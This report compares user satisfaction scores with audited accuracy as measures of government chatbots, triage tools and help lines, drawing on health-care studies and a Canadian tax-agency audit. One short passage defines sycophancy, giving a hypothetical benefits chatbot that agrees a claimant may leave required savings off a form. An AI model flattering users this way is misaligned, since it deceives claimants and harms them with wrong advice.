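# User satisfaction and audited competence as measures of AI in public services

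## What do satisfaction scores and competence audits each measure?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions about tax, benefits, health and schoolwork, and they judge these systems by user satisfaction and audited competence. A satisfaction score is the share of responding users who say they were satisfied with a service or found it useful. Audited competence is how often a service gives correct, complete and safe help, as judged by someone qualified to check it. The two figures can differ widely, for human staff as well as for AI. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the agency reported that 77% of callers to its telephone lines were satisfied, while auditors who phoned those lines with general questions about individual tax got an accurate answer 17% of the time.

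The systems fall into three groups. A government chatbot answers written questions about rules and services. If a parent asks GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, how to apply for free childcare, it replies with a short answer and a link to the official page. A triage tool advises people how urgently they need medical care. When someone types that a two-year-old has a fever and a rash, the tool recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or care at home. An AI tutor coaches a learner, such as a pupil who has added 1/2 to 1/3, got 2/5, and wants to know what went wrong.

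### What users report and what the logs count

Most data on users' perceptions come from a short form at the end of a visit. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, keeps a list of "High Impact Service Providers", the agencies whose services matter most to the public. Each must survey users after a transaction and submit the data every quarter. An agency that runs only one survey should put it at or near the end of the user's journey. OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) defines customer experience as the public's "perceptions of and overall satisfaction with" its dealings with an agency, and treats measures of it as being as important as financial and operational measures.

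A satisfaction score is the share of responses that are positive. The federal explainer *What is the Trust in Major Government Service Providers dashboard?* describes the method for a question about trust, and a satisfaction question works the same way. Users see a statement such as "This interaction increased my trust in" the agency, and respond with a thumb up or down or with a number from 1 to 5. The agency then divides the number of thumbs up, or of 4s and 5s, by the total number of responses. The target is 75%. If 200 people respond, 150 with a 4 or 5 and 50 with a 3, the service scores 75% and meets the target. It would get the same score if those 50 people had all chosen 1.

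The agency also asks users what made the difference and gives them a list of reasons to tick, including that the task was easy, it took a reasonable time, they understood the process and the staff were helpful. Another option, "My question was answered," is the closest the survey gets to measuring competence, but a tick records only what the user believes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, similarly asks chatbot users whether they were satisfied, whether the chatbot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue.

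British practice is similar. Government services must invite feedback when a user finishes, and the standard form, shown in *Get a GOV.UK feedback page*, has five options from "Very satisfied" to "Very dissatisfied" and a comment box. Chatbots allow a finer measure through thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users give to single answers. An analyst can compare each click with an expert's verdict on the same answer, which is not possible with one rating for a visit that included several answers.

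All these methods are subject to non-response bias, the error that arises because people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Some users don't respond because they are never asked. GovStack's *Satisfaction*, a design guide for digital public services, warns that satisfaction data lean towards users who reach the end of a service. At the IRS, people who give up on a live chat before an employee joins get no chance to comment, and the agency's reports counted 136,838 such chats in 2023 and 2024. Ratings can also be collected too early. *Measuring user satisfaction*, the British government's guidance for its service teams, gives the example of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone else. The online form ends when the claim is submitted, but the claimant's experience continues until the decision. People rating a chatbot's advice are usually in a similar position,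 because they rate it before acting on it.

Agencies also publish usage counts, such as the number of chats held or telephone calls avoided, which are easy to mistake for evidence of quality. IRS officials reported internally that a fall in telephone demand was related to their automated chatbots. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a report by the IRS's official watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS could not support this statement because it had never analysed how well the chat tools performed. A count of calls avoided can include taxpayers who got the right answer from a chatbot, those who believed a wrong answer, and those who gave up.

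Labels in the logs can make it even harder to tell whether a question was resolved. The IRS employees who staff its live chat close each conversation with a code, and one code, "resolved or deflected", covers both taxpayers whose questions they settled and taxpayers they sent to another part of the IRS. Some log entries were also wrong. TIGTA found a record of one employee handling 603 chats at once, on a system that permits three.

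### Four ways to check competence

A test query is a question with a known right answer that an auditor, posing as a user, asks a service. The auditor takes the question from the published rules, decides beforehand what a good answer must contain, and marks the reply. The Canadian auditors marked accuracy and completeness separately, which is sensible because an accurate reply can still leave out something important, such as a deadline. Auditors can also compare services fairly by asking each one the same questions. However, members of the public may ask about different things than auditors do, and in vaguer words.

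Transcript review avoids that by having experts score a sample of real conversations. The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, used subject experts and automated evaluation tools to score 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from its first public pilot (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). It counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that applies to the government's published guidance, and the answers that fail are often partly correct. Another body could pass those same answers and report a higher figure. Reviewers can also see only what the user typed, so if she forgot to mention that she is self-employed, an answer that is correct for the question she asked may still be wrong for her situation.

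Medical researchers rely heavily on vignettes, which are written cases with an agreed right answer. For example, a vignette might describe a 60-year-old man who has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and a panel of doctors has agreed that he needs an ambulance. The researcher enters the details into a triage tool and compares its advice with the panel's. Advice to book an appointment next week would be under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. Vignettes let researchers test rare emergencies without waiting for one or putting a patient at risk. However, the tool receives a neat summary that a frightened person might not produce.

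Test queries, transcript reviews and vignettes all assess what the system says, whereas direct observation records what real users achieve when they do a task with it. The British government's *Usability benchmarking a website or whole service* (2018) recommends recruiting 30 to 60 likely users, giving each no more than five tasks with a clear correct answer, and allowing up to ten minutes per task. The researcher notes who finishes, how long they take and who gives up, and asks how confident they are of having the right answer. Researchers also record which users wrongly think they have succeeded, since these people would look like satisfied customers on a feedback form. The Government Digital Service ran 99 remote sessions of this kind for GOV.UK Chat, with five timed tasks in each.

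### Why users often cannot judge the answer

Economists classify products by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only through use. Clothes are search goods because buyers can try them on. Nelson's example of an experience good was a can of tuna, which one has to taste. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after receiving them. Their main example was car repair, where the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

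Chiu and Karni (2020) note in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that a customer can usually tell afterwards whether a repair was sufficient to fix the problem, but not whether it was necessary. People who receive official advice may be unable to tell even whether it solved their problem. If a chatbot wrongly tells a carer that he does not qualify for a benefit, he will not apply, and no visible failure will alert him to the mistake. A trader who deducts an expense on bad advice may find out years later, if the tax office checks her return, or never.

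Medical advice has the same property for a different reason. Most minor illnesses clear up whatever anyone does, so a patient who stayed at home and recovered has learned little about whether staying at home was safe. In teaching, a pupil may feel sure they have understood a clear explanation. But to judge the lesson, they would have to know how much a different lesson would have taught them and whether they will still remember any of this one in a month.

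Expertise narrows the gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Like Darby and Karni, Dulleck and Kerschbamer study sellers who exploit buyers' ignorance for profit. A public chatbot earns nothing by overcharging, so the theory of fraud does not apply to it. But its users face the same gap in knowledge, and an honest mistake is as hard for them to detect as fraud.

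Advice is often a credence good, but not always. Anyone can check a chatbot's answer about an office's opening hours by going there. Most services mix qualities of several kinds. *Assessing Quality in High-Uncertainty Markets* (Lantzy, 2016) illustrates this with a restaurant meal, where diners can read the price beforehand and taste the food but must trust that the ingredients are organic. Similarly, people using a chatbot can judge its reply time, tone and wording from experience, but they often have to trust that its answer is correct.

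Satisfaction scores are best at measuring clarity, courtesy, speed and ease of access, which users experience directly. Experts are worse judges of these qualities. A tax specialist, for example, already understands the rule and is less likely to notice that a paragraph about it is unreadable. When the Government Digital Service showed people simulated answers at different speeds, satisfaction was higher with the faster ones. These qualities matter even when an answer is correct, because it is of little use to someone who cannot follow it or who left before it arrived. Scores measure access less reliably than the other qualities, since the people who never got through are the least likely to have seen a survey.

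Ratings may also carry some information about quality that users cannot see. Lantzy compared patients' online ratings of doctors with disciplinary sanctions by American state medical boards and found that the ratings somewhat predicted sanctions. The punctuality rating was the best single predictor, ahead of the rating for the doctor's knowledge. A plausible explanation is that doctors who are visibly careless also tend to be careless in ways patients don't notice. This probably does not carry over to software, because a chatbot has no equivalent of a doctor's lateness and can give a wrong answer as promptly and politely as a right one. Sanctions also identify only the worst doctors, so the finding is weak evidence that ratings can distinguish good doctors from middling ones.

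The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that speaks for taxpayers, recommended a measure for the IRS chatbots that covers the quality of the service and whether it resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already ran surveys. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* responds that measuring only satisfaction makes the data less useful, because it does not show why an interaction fails.

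### Three meanings of "the measures diverge"

People who say that satisfaction and competence diverge can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

A **level gap** is a large difference between a service's satisfaction score and its accuracy rate, as with the Canadian telephone lines. Level gaps are the most commonly reported kind of divergence because finding one takes only two published percentages. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a 4 out of 5 from a user and a pass from an expert may not be equally demanding, and the users and the auditors may have asked about different things. A stricter pass mark would widen or narrow the gap without any change in the service.

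**Item-level association** is the extent to which the answers that users rate higher are also the ones that experts find correct. Measuring it requires both judgments on the same answers. Identical overall figures for satisfaction and correctness don't establish this association, as an invented example shows. In the example, users rate 100 chatbot answers, and an expert then checks all of them.

| | Expert finds it correct | Expert finds it wrong | Total |
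|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| User not satisfied | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Satisfaction and accuracy are both 80%, so there is no gap between their levels. But 80% of the answers were correct both among those that users liked (64 of 80) and among those they disliked (16 of 20), so the agency can't use the rating to judge whether an answer was right. A manager who checked only the 20 disliked answers would find four mistakes, the same number to expect from 20 answers picked at random, and would miss the other 16, which are among the answers that users liked.

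The same totals, 80% satisfaction and 80% correct answers, can describe very different services. If users had liked all 80 correct answers and disliked all 20 wrong ones, their ratings would have separated right from wrong answers perfectly. The totals would also be the same if users had liked all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the correct ones, but then every disliked answer would be correct, and the ratings would be misleading as a guide to errors.

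A **reversal** is a change to a system that raises its satisfaction ratings but lowers its competence. Detecting one requires measuring both on two versions of the system. GOV.UK Chat shows how a reversal could happen. Its answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, and people preferred faster ones. The Government Digital Service describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy in the models available to it, and it chose accuracy. A team that measured only satisfaction might have switched to a faster, less accurate model and seen its scores rise.

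Agreement can please users just as speed does. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts support. A benefits chatbot is sycophantic if it tells a claimant he is right to leave his savings off the form when the rules require him to declare them.

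## Did satisfaction track quality in public services before AI?

Researchers compared satisfaction with quality long before public bodies had chatbots, mostly in health care, where patient surveys are routine and outsiders can check medical records to see what was done. Patients who report better experiences tend to get somewhat better and safer care, but the link is weak and some careful studies found none.

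### Ratings set against medical records

*Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang et al., 2006) studied 236 Americans aged 65 or over in two managed-care plans who were at risk of declining health. The researchers checked 13 months of each patient's care, mostly using medical records, against 207 indicators of good practice for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and incontinence. The patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average, but had received the recommended care 55% of the time, according to RAND (2006), the research institute that led the project.

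The difference between those two figures is a level gap, and is hard to interpret for the same reasons as other level gaps. Comparing patients with one another is more useful. Patients who received more of the recommended care did not give significantly higher ratings than those who received less. Patients did give higher ratings when their doctors communicated well.

The study included only 236 patients, and most ratings were presumably near the top of the scale, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation between satisfaction and quality. Its results do make a strong correlation unlikely, at least for frail older people.

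### Satisfaction, spending and death

A larger study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), raised the possibility that satisfying patients harms them. It used two years of national survey data on each of 51,946 American adults and traced deaths in part of the sample up to the end of 2006. Its satisfaction measure combined an overall rating of care with four questions about how well doctors communicated.

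According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, the most satisfied patients made fewer emergency visits than the least satisfied, but had more hospital admissions and higher spending, both in total and on drugs. Their death rate was also 26% higher, as reported by the Advisory Board (2012), a health-care research firm. Fenton told Cardiology Today (2012) that trying to satisfy patients might "lead to unnecessary care that comes with health risks without benefits". If he was right, doctors who agree to every request for a scan or a prescription are getting higher ratings for worse care.

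The study cannot establish that, because sicker people may be both more satisfied and more likely to die. A woman with severe heart failure sees her doctor often and may come to like him. She also goes into hospital more often, takes more drugs and has a higher risk of dying, whether or not he gives in to her requests. Researchers can adjust for the illnesses a survey records, but a list of diagnoses gives little information about how severe each one is.

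Ron Hays of UCLA, one of Chang's co-authors, also objected that more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey, and that more than half of the patients with the best experiences reported worse ones a year later. So the study often linked a death to an opinion the patient may no longer have held. Hays also pointed out that only 21% of the 1,287 deaths were of a kind that health care could have prevented. If all the extra deaths were of that kind, satisfied patients would have died of those causes at more than twice the rate of dissatisfied ones, which is hard to believe. Unnecessary treatment could have killed people in ways this classification misses, but nobody has shown that it did.

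Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) likewise suggested in *Satisfied to Death* that the result might be spurious. Fenton's group returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) and acknowledged that the first study had included few deaths and that its estimates were imprecise.

Some evidence on spending also points the other way. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study by Tsai and colleagues of major operations paid for by Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people. Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, mainly because patients needed less care after leaving hospital and fewer were readmitted. Fenton's study is therefore poor evidence that satisfaction causes deaths, but it better supports the more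 modest point that a high satisfaction score doesn't show that patients are doing well.

### What reviews of many studies found

The main case for a link between satisfaction and quality comes from Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety*. They reviewed 55 studies from hospitals and primary care and found positive links more often than no link. Patients with better experiences had better health, by their own account and on objective measures. They were also more likely to take their medicine as prescribed and to use screening and immunisation services.

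Much of this could happen even if patients were poor judges of medical care. Patients who trust their doctor are more likely to take their medication, and taking it helps. That is a good reason to care about patients' experience, but it doesn't make their ratings a test of the doctor's competence. Doyle and colleagues reported only "some evidence" of a positive link between patient experience and the technical quality of care, which is the closest thing in the review to audited competence.

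King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, examined the link with safety again and found weaker evidence for it. Of the 30 studies they found, seven reported a consistent positive link, six reported none and 17 had mixed results. Seven of the mixed studies leaned towards a link, five leaned against one, and the results of the other five depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

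No study in the review found that worse patient experiences went with better safety, which counts against the idea that hospitals generally please patients at the expense of their safety. But King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial. All concerned hospital and specialist care, and none examined fast access to health advice, which is what a triage tool offers. The reviewers work for the Picker Institute, a charity that runs patient surveys, so they had some interest in finding that surveys track safety. That makes their lukewarm result more credible than an enthusiastic one would have been.

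### Litter, which anyone can see

A comparison from outside medicine was more favourable to ratings. New York City's Scorecard inspection programme measures how clean the streets and sidewalks are, according to *Evaluating Municipal Services* by the New York City Mayor's Office of Operations. In *Measuring Street Cleanliness*, Van Ryzin, Immerwahr and Altman (2008) compared trained observers' scores with residents' ratings and found that residents tended to give better ratings where the observers had found cleaner streets.

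Residents can notice litter without training, and they see the same streets as the inspectors. But Chang's patients couldn't tell when their doctor had failed to order a test they should have had. The two studies suggest that ratings follow quality when people can see the result, and otherwise follow expectations and the provider's manner. The theory of credence goods would predict the same pattern.

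Two studies are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than visibility. The New Yorkers rated only the cleanliness of streets, while the patients rated a year of medical care overall. A comparison within one kind of service is a fairer test.

### Does visibility explain the pattern?

Some of the hospital studies that King and colleagues reviewed fit the explanation well. Lawton and colleagues found that patients' overall satisfaction was correlated with how safe they thought their care was, but not with what staff said about safety on the same wards. But the same patients gave both the satisfaction scores and the safety judgments, so a bad mood might have lowered both. A study of falls avoided this problem by taking its data on falls from medical records. Wards with fewer falls had more satisfied patients, and the patient who falls will notice it, as will often the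 whole ward.

Other results fit less well. Kemp and colleagues also used medical records and found that patients who had at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings. But four studies of recorded complications and similar indicators found no link with patients' experience, although patients must have noticed many of the complications.

People can evidently see a fault in a service and still say they are satisfied. In Nigeria, patients could see when a clinic had no power or its pharmacy had run out of drugs, but neither problem lowered satisfaction, according to the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*. When interviewers read out 20 positive statements about the visit, at least 90% of patients agreed with every one.

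The rule also fails in the other direction, since ratings sometimes follow things patients cannot see. In Nigeria, satisfaction was slightly higher at clinics whose staff did better at diagnosing hypothetical cases. Aiken and colleagues, another of the teams in King's review, found that patients were less likely to rate a hospital highly if more of its nurses had given it a failing grade for safety. This is probably because well-run hospitals do many things well, including some that patients notice.

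A study in Paraguay by Das and Sohnesen found that doctors who put in more effort had more satisfied patients. But among patients of the same doctor, those who got more effort were no more satisfied than those who got less. Ratings could therefore help distinguish one doctor from another without showing which visits had gone well. A government chatbot is like a single doctor who sees everybody, so an agency can use ratings to find the chatbot's wrong answers only if users tend to rate those answers lower than correct ones. A link between hospital quality and patient satisfaction is not evidence that they do.

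### How expectations shape satisfaction

Expectations help explain why visible faults sometimes leave ratings unchanged. On the usual account, satisfaction is how well an experience meets a person's expectations. If two people each wait 40 minutes at a benefits office, the one who expected to lose the whole morning leaves pleased and the one who expected to wait ten minutes leaves annoyed, so they rate the same service differently. By the same logic, a bad service can get high ratings from people who have learned to expect nothing better.

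Researchers measure expectations by asking everyone to rate the same written case, so any difference in the ratings must come from the people rather than the care. *Expectations of healthcare quality* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries. In one vignette, a nurse sees a patient about his high blood pressure. She is courteous and changes his medicine, but doesn't take his blood pressure or ask about his symptoms. Of those who read it, 53% rated the care good, very good or excellent.

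Roder-DeWan and colleagues concluded that low expectations, rather than ignorance of medicine, were behind the ratings. Anybody can judge whether a patient is treated well as a person, yet 54% to 57% of respondents also gave a rating of good or better to vignettes in which that treatment was poor. People who said that health workers had discriminated against them in the past were more likely to approve of the courteous but careless nurse, which fits this conclusion. However, the survey had no vignette describing good care, so it is hard to separate low expectations from a habit of clicking "good".

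A later survey suggests that the 53% figure is far too high as a general estimate. Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, asked 18,312 recent users of health care to rate one vignette of poor care and one of adequate care. Only 8% rated the poor care good or better, compared with 70% for the adequate care. Lewis and colleagues counted "good" as too low a rating for adequate care, so by their count 64% of respondents under-rated it. That seems a harsh standard, because calling adequate care "good" is hardly a misjudgement.

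They attribute the difference from the earlier survey to the design of their vignettes, to nationally representative samples and to the inclusion of people with less education and lower incomes. The last reason can't explain the difference by itself, because in both surveys people with less education were more likely to accept poor care. The vignettes probably matter most. Either way, the expectation account needs qualifying, because most people can recognise poor care when someone spells out what a doctor did and failed to do, although nobody does that for them in a real consultation.

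Expectations also vary for reasons unrelated to the service. The share of people who rated the poor care fair or better ranged from 6% in the UK to 41% in South Korea, so a raw comparison of satisfaction between those countries would mean little. People who thought their government had handled COVID-19 very well were also more tolerant of the poor care. Ratings of a government chatbot may likewise partly reflect what users think of the government.

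*Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8) among Syrian mental health and psychosocial support service users* objects to the theory on the grounds that expectations shift with the setting and with past experience. It adds that people who depend on a few services may hesitate to criticise them for fear of losing access. Their high ratings would then reflect caution, regardless of what they had expected.

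The wording of a survey can also raise scores. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to hear either positive statements, such as "The lab fees were reasonable today", or negative ones, such as "The lab fees were too expensive", and asked whether they agreed. Satisfaction was 95% with the positive wording and 87% with the negative, so the negative wording more than doubled the share of dissatisfied answers. On lab fees the gap was 19 percentage points. Because of the random assignment, differences in care cannot explain these results. The US government's statement "This interaction increased my trust" is also worded positively and may inflate agencies' scores in the same way.

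### Overall ratings and specific questions

To give an overall rating, people have to remember everything that happened, decide how much each part matters, compare the result with their own standard and turn it into a number. Their expectations can affect most of those steps. They only have to report what happened when the question is specific, such as whether anyone explained the side effects of a medicine.

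A 2006 *BMJ* editorial, *Can patients assess the quality of health care?*, argued for asking patients to report what happened in their care rather than rate it. It noted that even a doctor's peers find it hard to rate technical skill reliably, and that doing so is nearly impossible for an untrained patient. But a patient can say whether she got a plan for managing her diabetes at home. UCLA's *Patient Experience Surveys Are Not Harming Patients or Physicians* makes a similar case and adds that managers can act on such reports more easily than on ratings.

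If this is right, specific questions should track safety better than overall ratings do. King and colleagues think that they might, because all six studies that found no link had used only overall measures. The totals in their review allow a fuller comparison:

| What the study asked patients about | Consistent link with safety | Mixed results | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
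| At least one specific aspect of care | 2 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

The zero may partly reflect the number of questions each study tested. A study that tests ten questions has ten chances to find a link, and finding one is enough to move it from "no link" to "mixed". The studies of overall experience also found a consistent link more often, in 5 out of 16 cases against 2 out of 14. These counts are not enough to show which kind of question works better.

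Answers to single questions are noisy. Mercier and colleagues found that most of their questions, taken separately, showed no significant link with adverse events. When they combined the answers into scores, patients who had suffered an adverse event reported worse experiences in four of seven areas. Averaging several answers cancels out some of the random error in each. An average of specific reports therefore differs from an overall rating, although both are single numbers.

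The strongest argument for specific survey questions is that the person who writes them can supply knowledge that the user lacks. A claimant may not know that her savings affect her benefit, so she won't mark a chatbot down for failing to mention them. But if she is asked in a survey whether the chatbot asked about her savings, she can answer, and an expert will know how to interpret a "no". She still can't tell whether the chatbot applied the savings rule correctly, so somebody has to check the chatbot's answer.

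## What did outside testers find when they questioned government help lines and chatbots?

Auditors and journalists who questioned government help lines and chatbots found many wrong answers, sometimes from services whose own figures looked good. The most detailed case is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and also pays benefits. There are three very different figures for its telephone lines, all for human agents, not software.

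| Figure | Who judged | Which calls |
|---|---|---|
| 77% satisfied | Callers who took a survey | Under 2% of the calls that agents answered |
| 92% accurate | The agency's own evaluators | Recordings of real calls, about three-quarters of them about the caller's own account |
| 17% accurate | The Auditor General's staff | Test calls with general questions about individual tax |

All three can be true at once, because the judges and the calls were different each time.

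### What the satisfaction score can prove

The survey behind the 77% left out everyone who never reached an agent, as the Office of the Auditor General of Canada pointed out. In the 2024–25 fiscal year the agency received 32.2 million calls, and its agents answered 10.4 million of them. Another 7.6 million calls ended before the caller got through, and the telephone system sent 8.6 million to an automated service without offering an agent. Many of these were repeat attempts by the same people.

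The score is weak evidence even about the calls that agents answered. If the surveys had covered exactly 2% of those calls, the 77% of respondents who were satisfied would account for only 1.54% of them. Nobody knows what the other 98% of callers thought, so without some assumption about them, the true satisfaction rate could have been anywhere from about 1.5%, if all of them were dissatisfied, to about 99.5%, if all of them were satisfied. The real range is slightly wider, because the surveys covered less than 2%.

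Neither extreme is plausible, but the calculation shows how much the overall satisfaction rate depends on the missing callers. If 60% of them were satisfied, the rate for all answered calls would be just over 60%, whatever the rate among survey respondents.

Collecting more responses of the same kind would not help much. At the 2024–25 call volume, 2% would be about 208,000 surveys. If the agency had picked that many callers at random and all had responded, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of only 2,000 callers, nearly all of whom responded, would have a margin of about two points, but it would be far better evidence than 208,000 responses from people who may not be typical.

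Complaints about the contact centres rose by 145% over three years, from 1,673 in 2021–22 to 4,104 in 2024–25. The rise raises doubts about the 77% satisfaction score but doesn't disprove it. Even in the worst year there was only about one complaint for every 2,500 answered calls, and a caller who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain.

### What happened when the auditors rang

Between February and May 2025 the auditors made 167 calls, 17 of them to a dedicated line for Canada's northern territories. They asked up to five general questions, which the agent could answer without opening anyone's tax file. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each area of the service, and scored the answers to general questions separately from the answers about the caller's own account.

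| Area | Test calls, general questions: accurate | Test calls, general questions: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% that made the news is the lowest accuracy figure in the table. In recordings of real calls, the same auditors found that callers with general questions about individual tax got an accurate answer half the time. Real callers may have asked easier questions, since even a request for the contact details of another part of the agency counts as general. The recordings are also weak evidence here. Only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general, so each percentage in that column is probably based on about ten calls.

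Agents did much better on individual-tax and benefits accounts, where calls are often fairly easy. About 45% of the questions concerned My Account, the agency's online portal, such as a question about an error code. Other callers wanted copies of documents or an update on a child benefit application. An agent can usually read the answers to such questions off a screen, but needs to know the rules to explain who qualifies for a credit.

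A chatbot that cannot see anyone's account gets only general questions, so the fair comparison is with human agents answering general questions. According to the auditors' evidence, agents answer general questions about individual tax badly.

### Why the agency's own reviews gave 92%

The Canada Revenue Agency checks its agents by transcript review, using recordings. Its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) explains that trained evaluators listen to complete calls and mark them against a standard checklist. Several evaluators assess each agent, and team leaders do not mark their own teams. The agency found by this method that its agents' information was accurate in 92% of cases and their service was professional and efficient in 96%.

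The difference from 17% may be because the evaluators were too lenient. To check, the auditors re-marked a sample of 51 of the agency's reviews.

| Area | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business tax | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The agency's evaluators and the auditors gave fairly similar marks for accuracy but not for completeness. In business tax, the agency rated every call complete, while the auditors thought half of them left something out. One evaluator had marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's answers, though the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when a review uncovered an error, nobody had corrected it with the caller.

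If lenient marking accounts for only a few points of accuracy, most of the difference must come from the questions asked. A rough calculation for individual tax supports this. Assume that 80% of calls concern the caller's account and are answered with 93% accuracy, and that the other 20% are general. If 17% of general questions get an accurate answer, accuracy over all calls is about 78%. If 50% do, as in the recordings, it is about 84%, the same figure the auditors reached when they re-marked the agency's reviews. The samples are small and the match may be luck, but around 80% is a more reasonable estimate for individual-tax calls as a whole than 17% or 92%.

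The agency's more recent figures complicate this account. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* splits 164,616 reviews by type of call and gives 91% accuracy for account questions and 94% for general ones. If general questions were lowering the service's accuracy, the agency's evaluators should have found the reverse. Real callers' general questions may be mostly easy, or evaluators may find it harder to spot a misstated tax rule than a misread screen. The auditors did not publish their second marking by type of question, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

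### The agency's reply

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings and recommendations but objected to how people were using the 17% figure. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, published a month after the audit, states that only 50 of the 167 test calls concerned individual tax, that general enquiries make up roughly 20% of all calls, and that the Auditor General never said the 17% applied to the whole service.

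All three points are fair. Some politicians did read too much into the number. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026) records an opposition member, Gérard Deltell, telling the finance minister that 83% of the information people received was wrong.

The rest of the reply is less convincing. The agency described general enquiries as "inherently more challenging" because the answers depend on people's circumstances and on changing rules. That is plausible, but its own evaluators gave general calls the higher score. The agency was right that the Auditor General had confirmed a high degree of accuracy for calls about personal accounts, with 93% for individual tax and 98% for benefits. But it didn't mention business accounts, on which agents gave accurate answers 71% of the time and complete answers 61% of the time.

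Ministers attacked the size of the auditors' sample. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee that the auditors had "looked at 50 calls out of 32 million". Wayne Long, the junior minister responsible for the agency, had said at an earlier hearing that he would take the agency's 100,000 reviews over 167 calls "any day", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2025).

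This is mostly a mistake about sampling, because a sample's precision depends on how many calls are in it and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the 50 calls were a random sample, a result of 17% would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, which is a wide range but far below 92%. And if the agency's evaluators tend to miss a certain kind of error, reviewing 100,000 calls instead of 100 won't correct for that.

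Champagne's better argument was that the Auditor General gets about the same figures as the agency when she uses the agency's method. This is roughly true for accuracy. It supports the 92% figure for ordinary calls without casting doubt on the 17% figure for the questions the auditors asked. The main weakness of the test calls is that the auditors chose the questions and used only a few, so the result may reflect the questions as much as the agents.

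The audit also found that the way the agency scored its agents was a likely cause of the errors. Call speed and schedule adherence made up 45% of an agent's score, communication made up 11.25%, and completeness and accuracy together made up 9%. An agent could therefore score well by being quick, punctual and pleasant, all qualities callers can judge for themselves. In February 2026 an agency official told the committee that the agency was still working on changing the scoring and had to consult the union.

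### Charlie and its successor

The auditors gave the agency's chatbot, Charlie, a much smaller test. They asked it six questions, two each on individual tax, benefits and business tax, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy reliably, but doing worse than general tools on its own subject is still a poor result for a specialised chatbot.

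In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan said Charlie did poorly on questions about business because the agency had loaded it only with general information about personal income tax. But only two of the six questions were about business, and Charlie got four wrong. Her explanation accounts for all four errors only if Charlie also lacked information about benefits. In that case, its main fault was answering questions it had no information about.

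The agency had no comparable satisfaction score for Charlie in the audit. The 77% came from people who had spoken to agents, so the difference between it and two out of six does not measure the gap between what chatbot users think of the service and what they get.

In *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, Nardi (2025) reported that the Canada Revenue Agency had spent over $18 million on Charlie since 2018–19, mostly on salaries, and that people had asked it over 18 million questions. The agency told Parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70%.

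In 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency moved to a generative chatbot, which composes its own answers from the government's website. The agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a hearing, describes a plan to expand the chatbot's source material that November from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000. Nardi reported that testing before release suggested the new chatbot was right "approximately 90%" of the time. The agency had no figure for the live service and said it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing all the transcripts.

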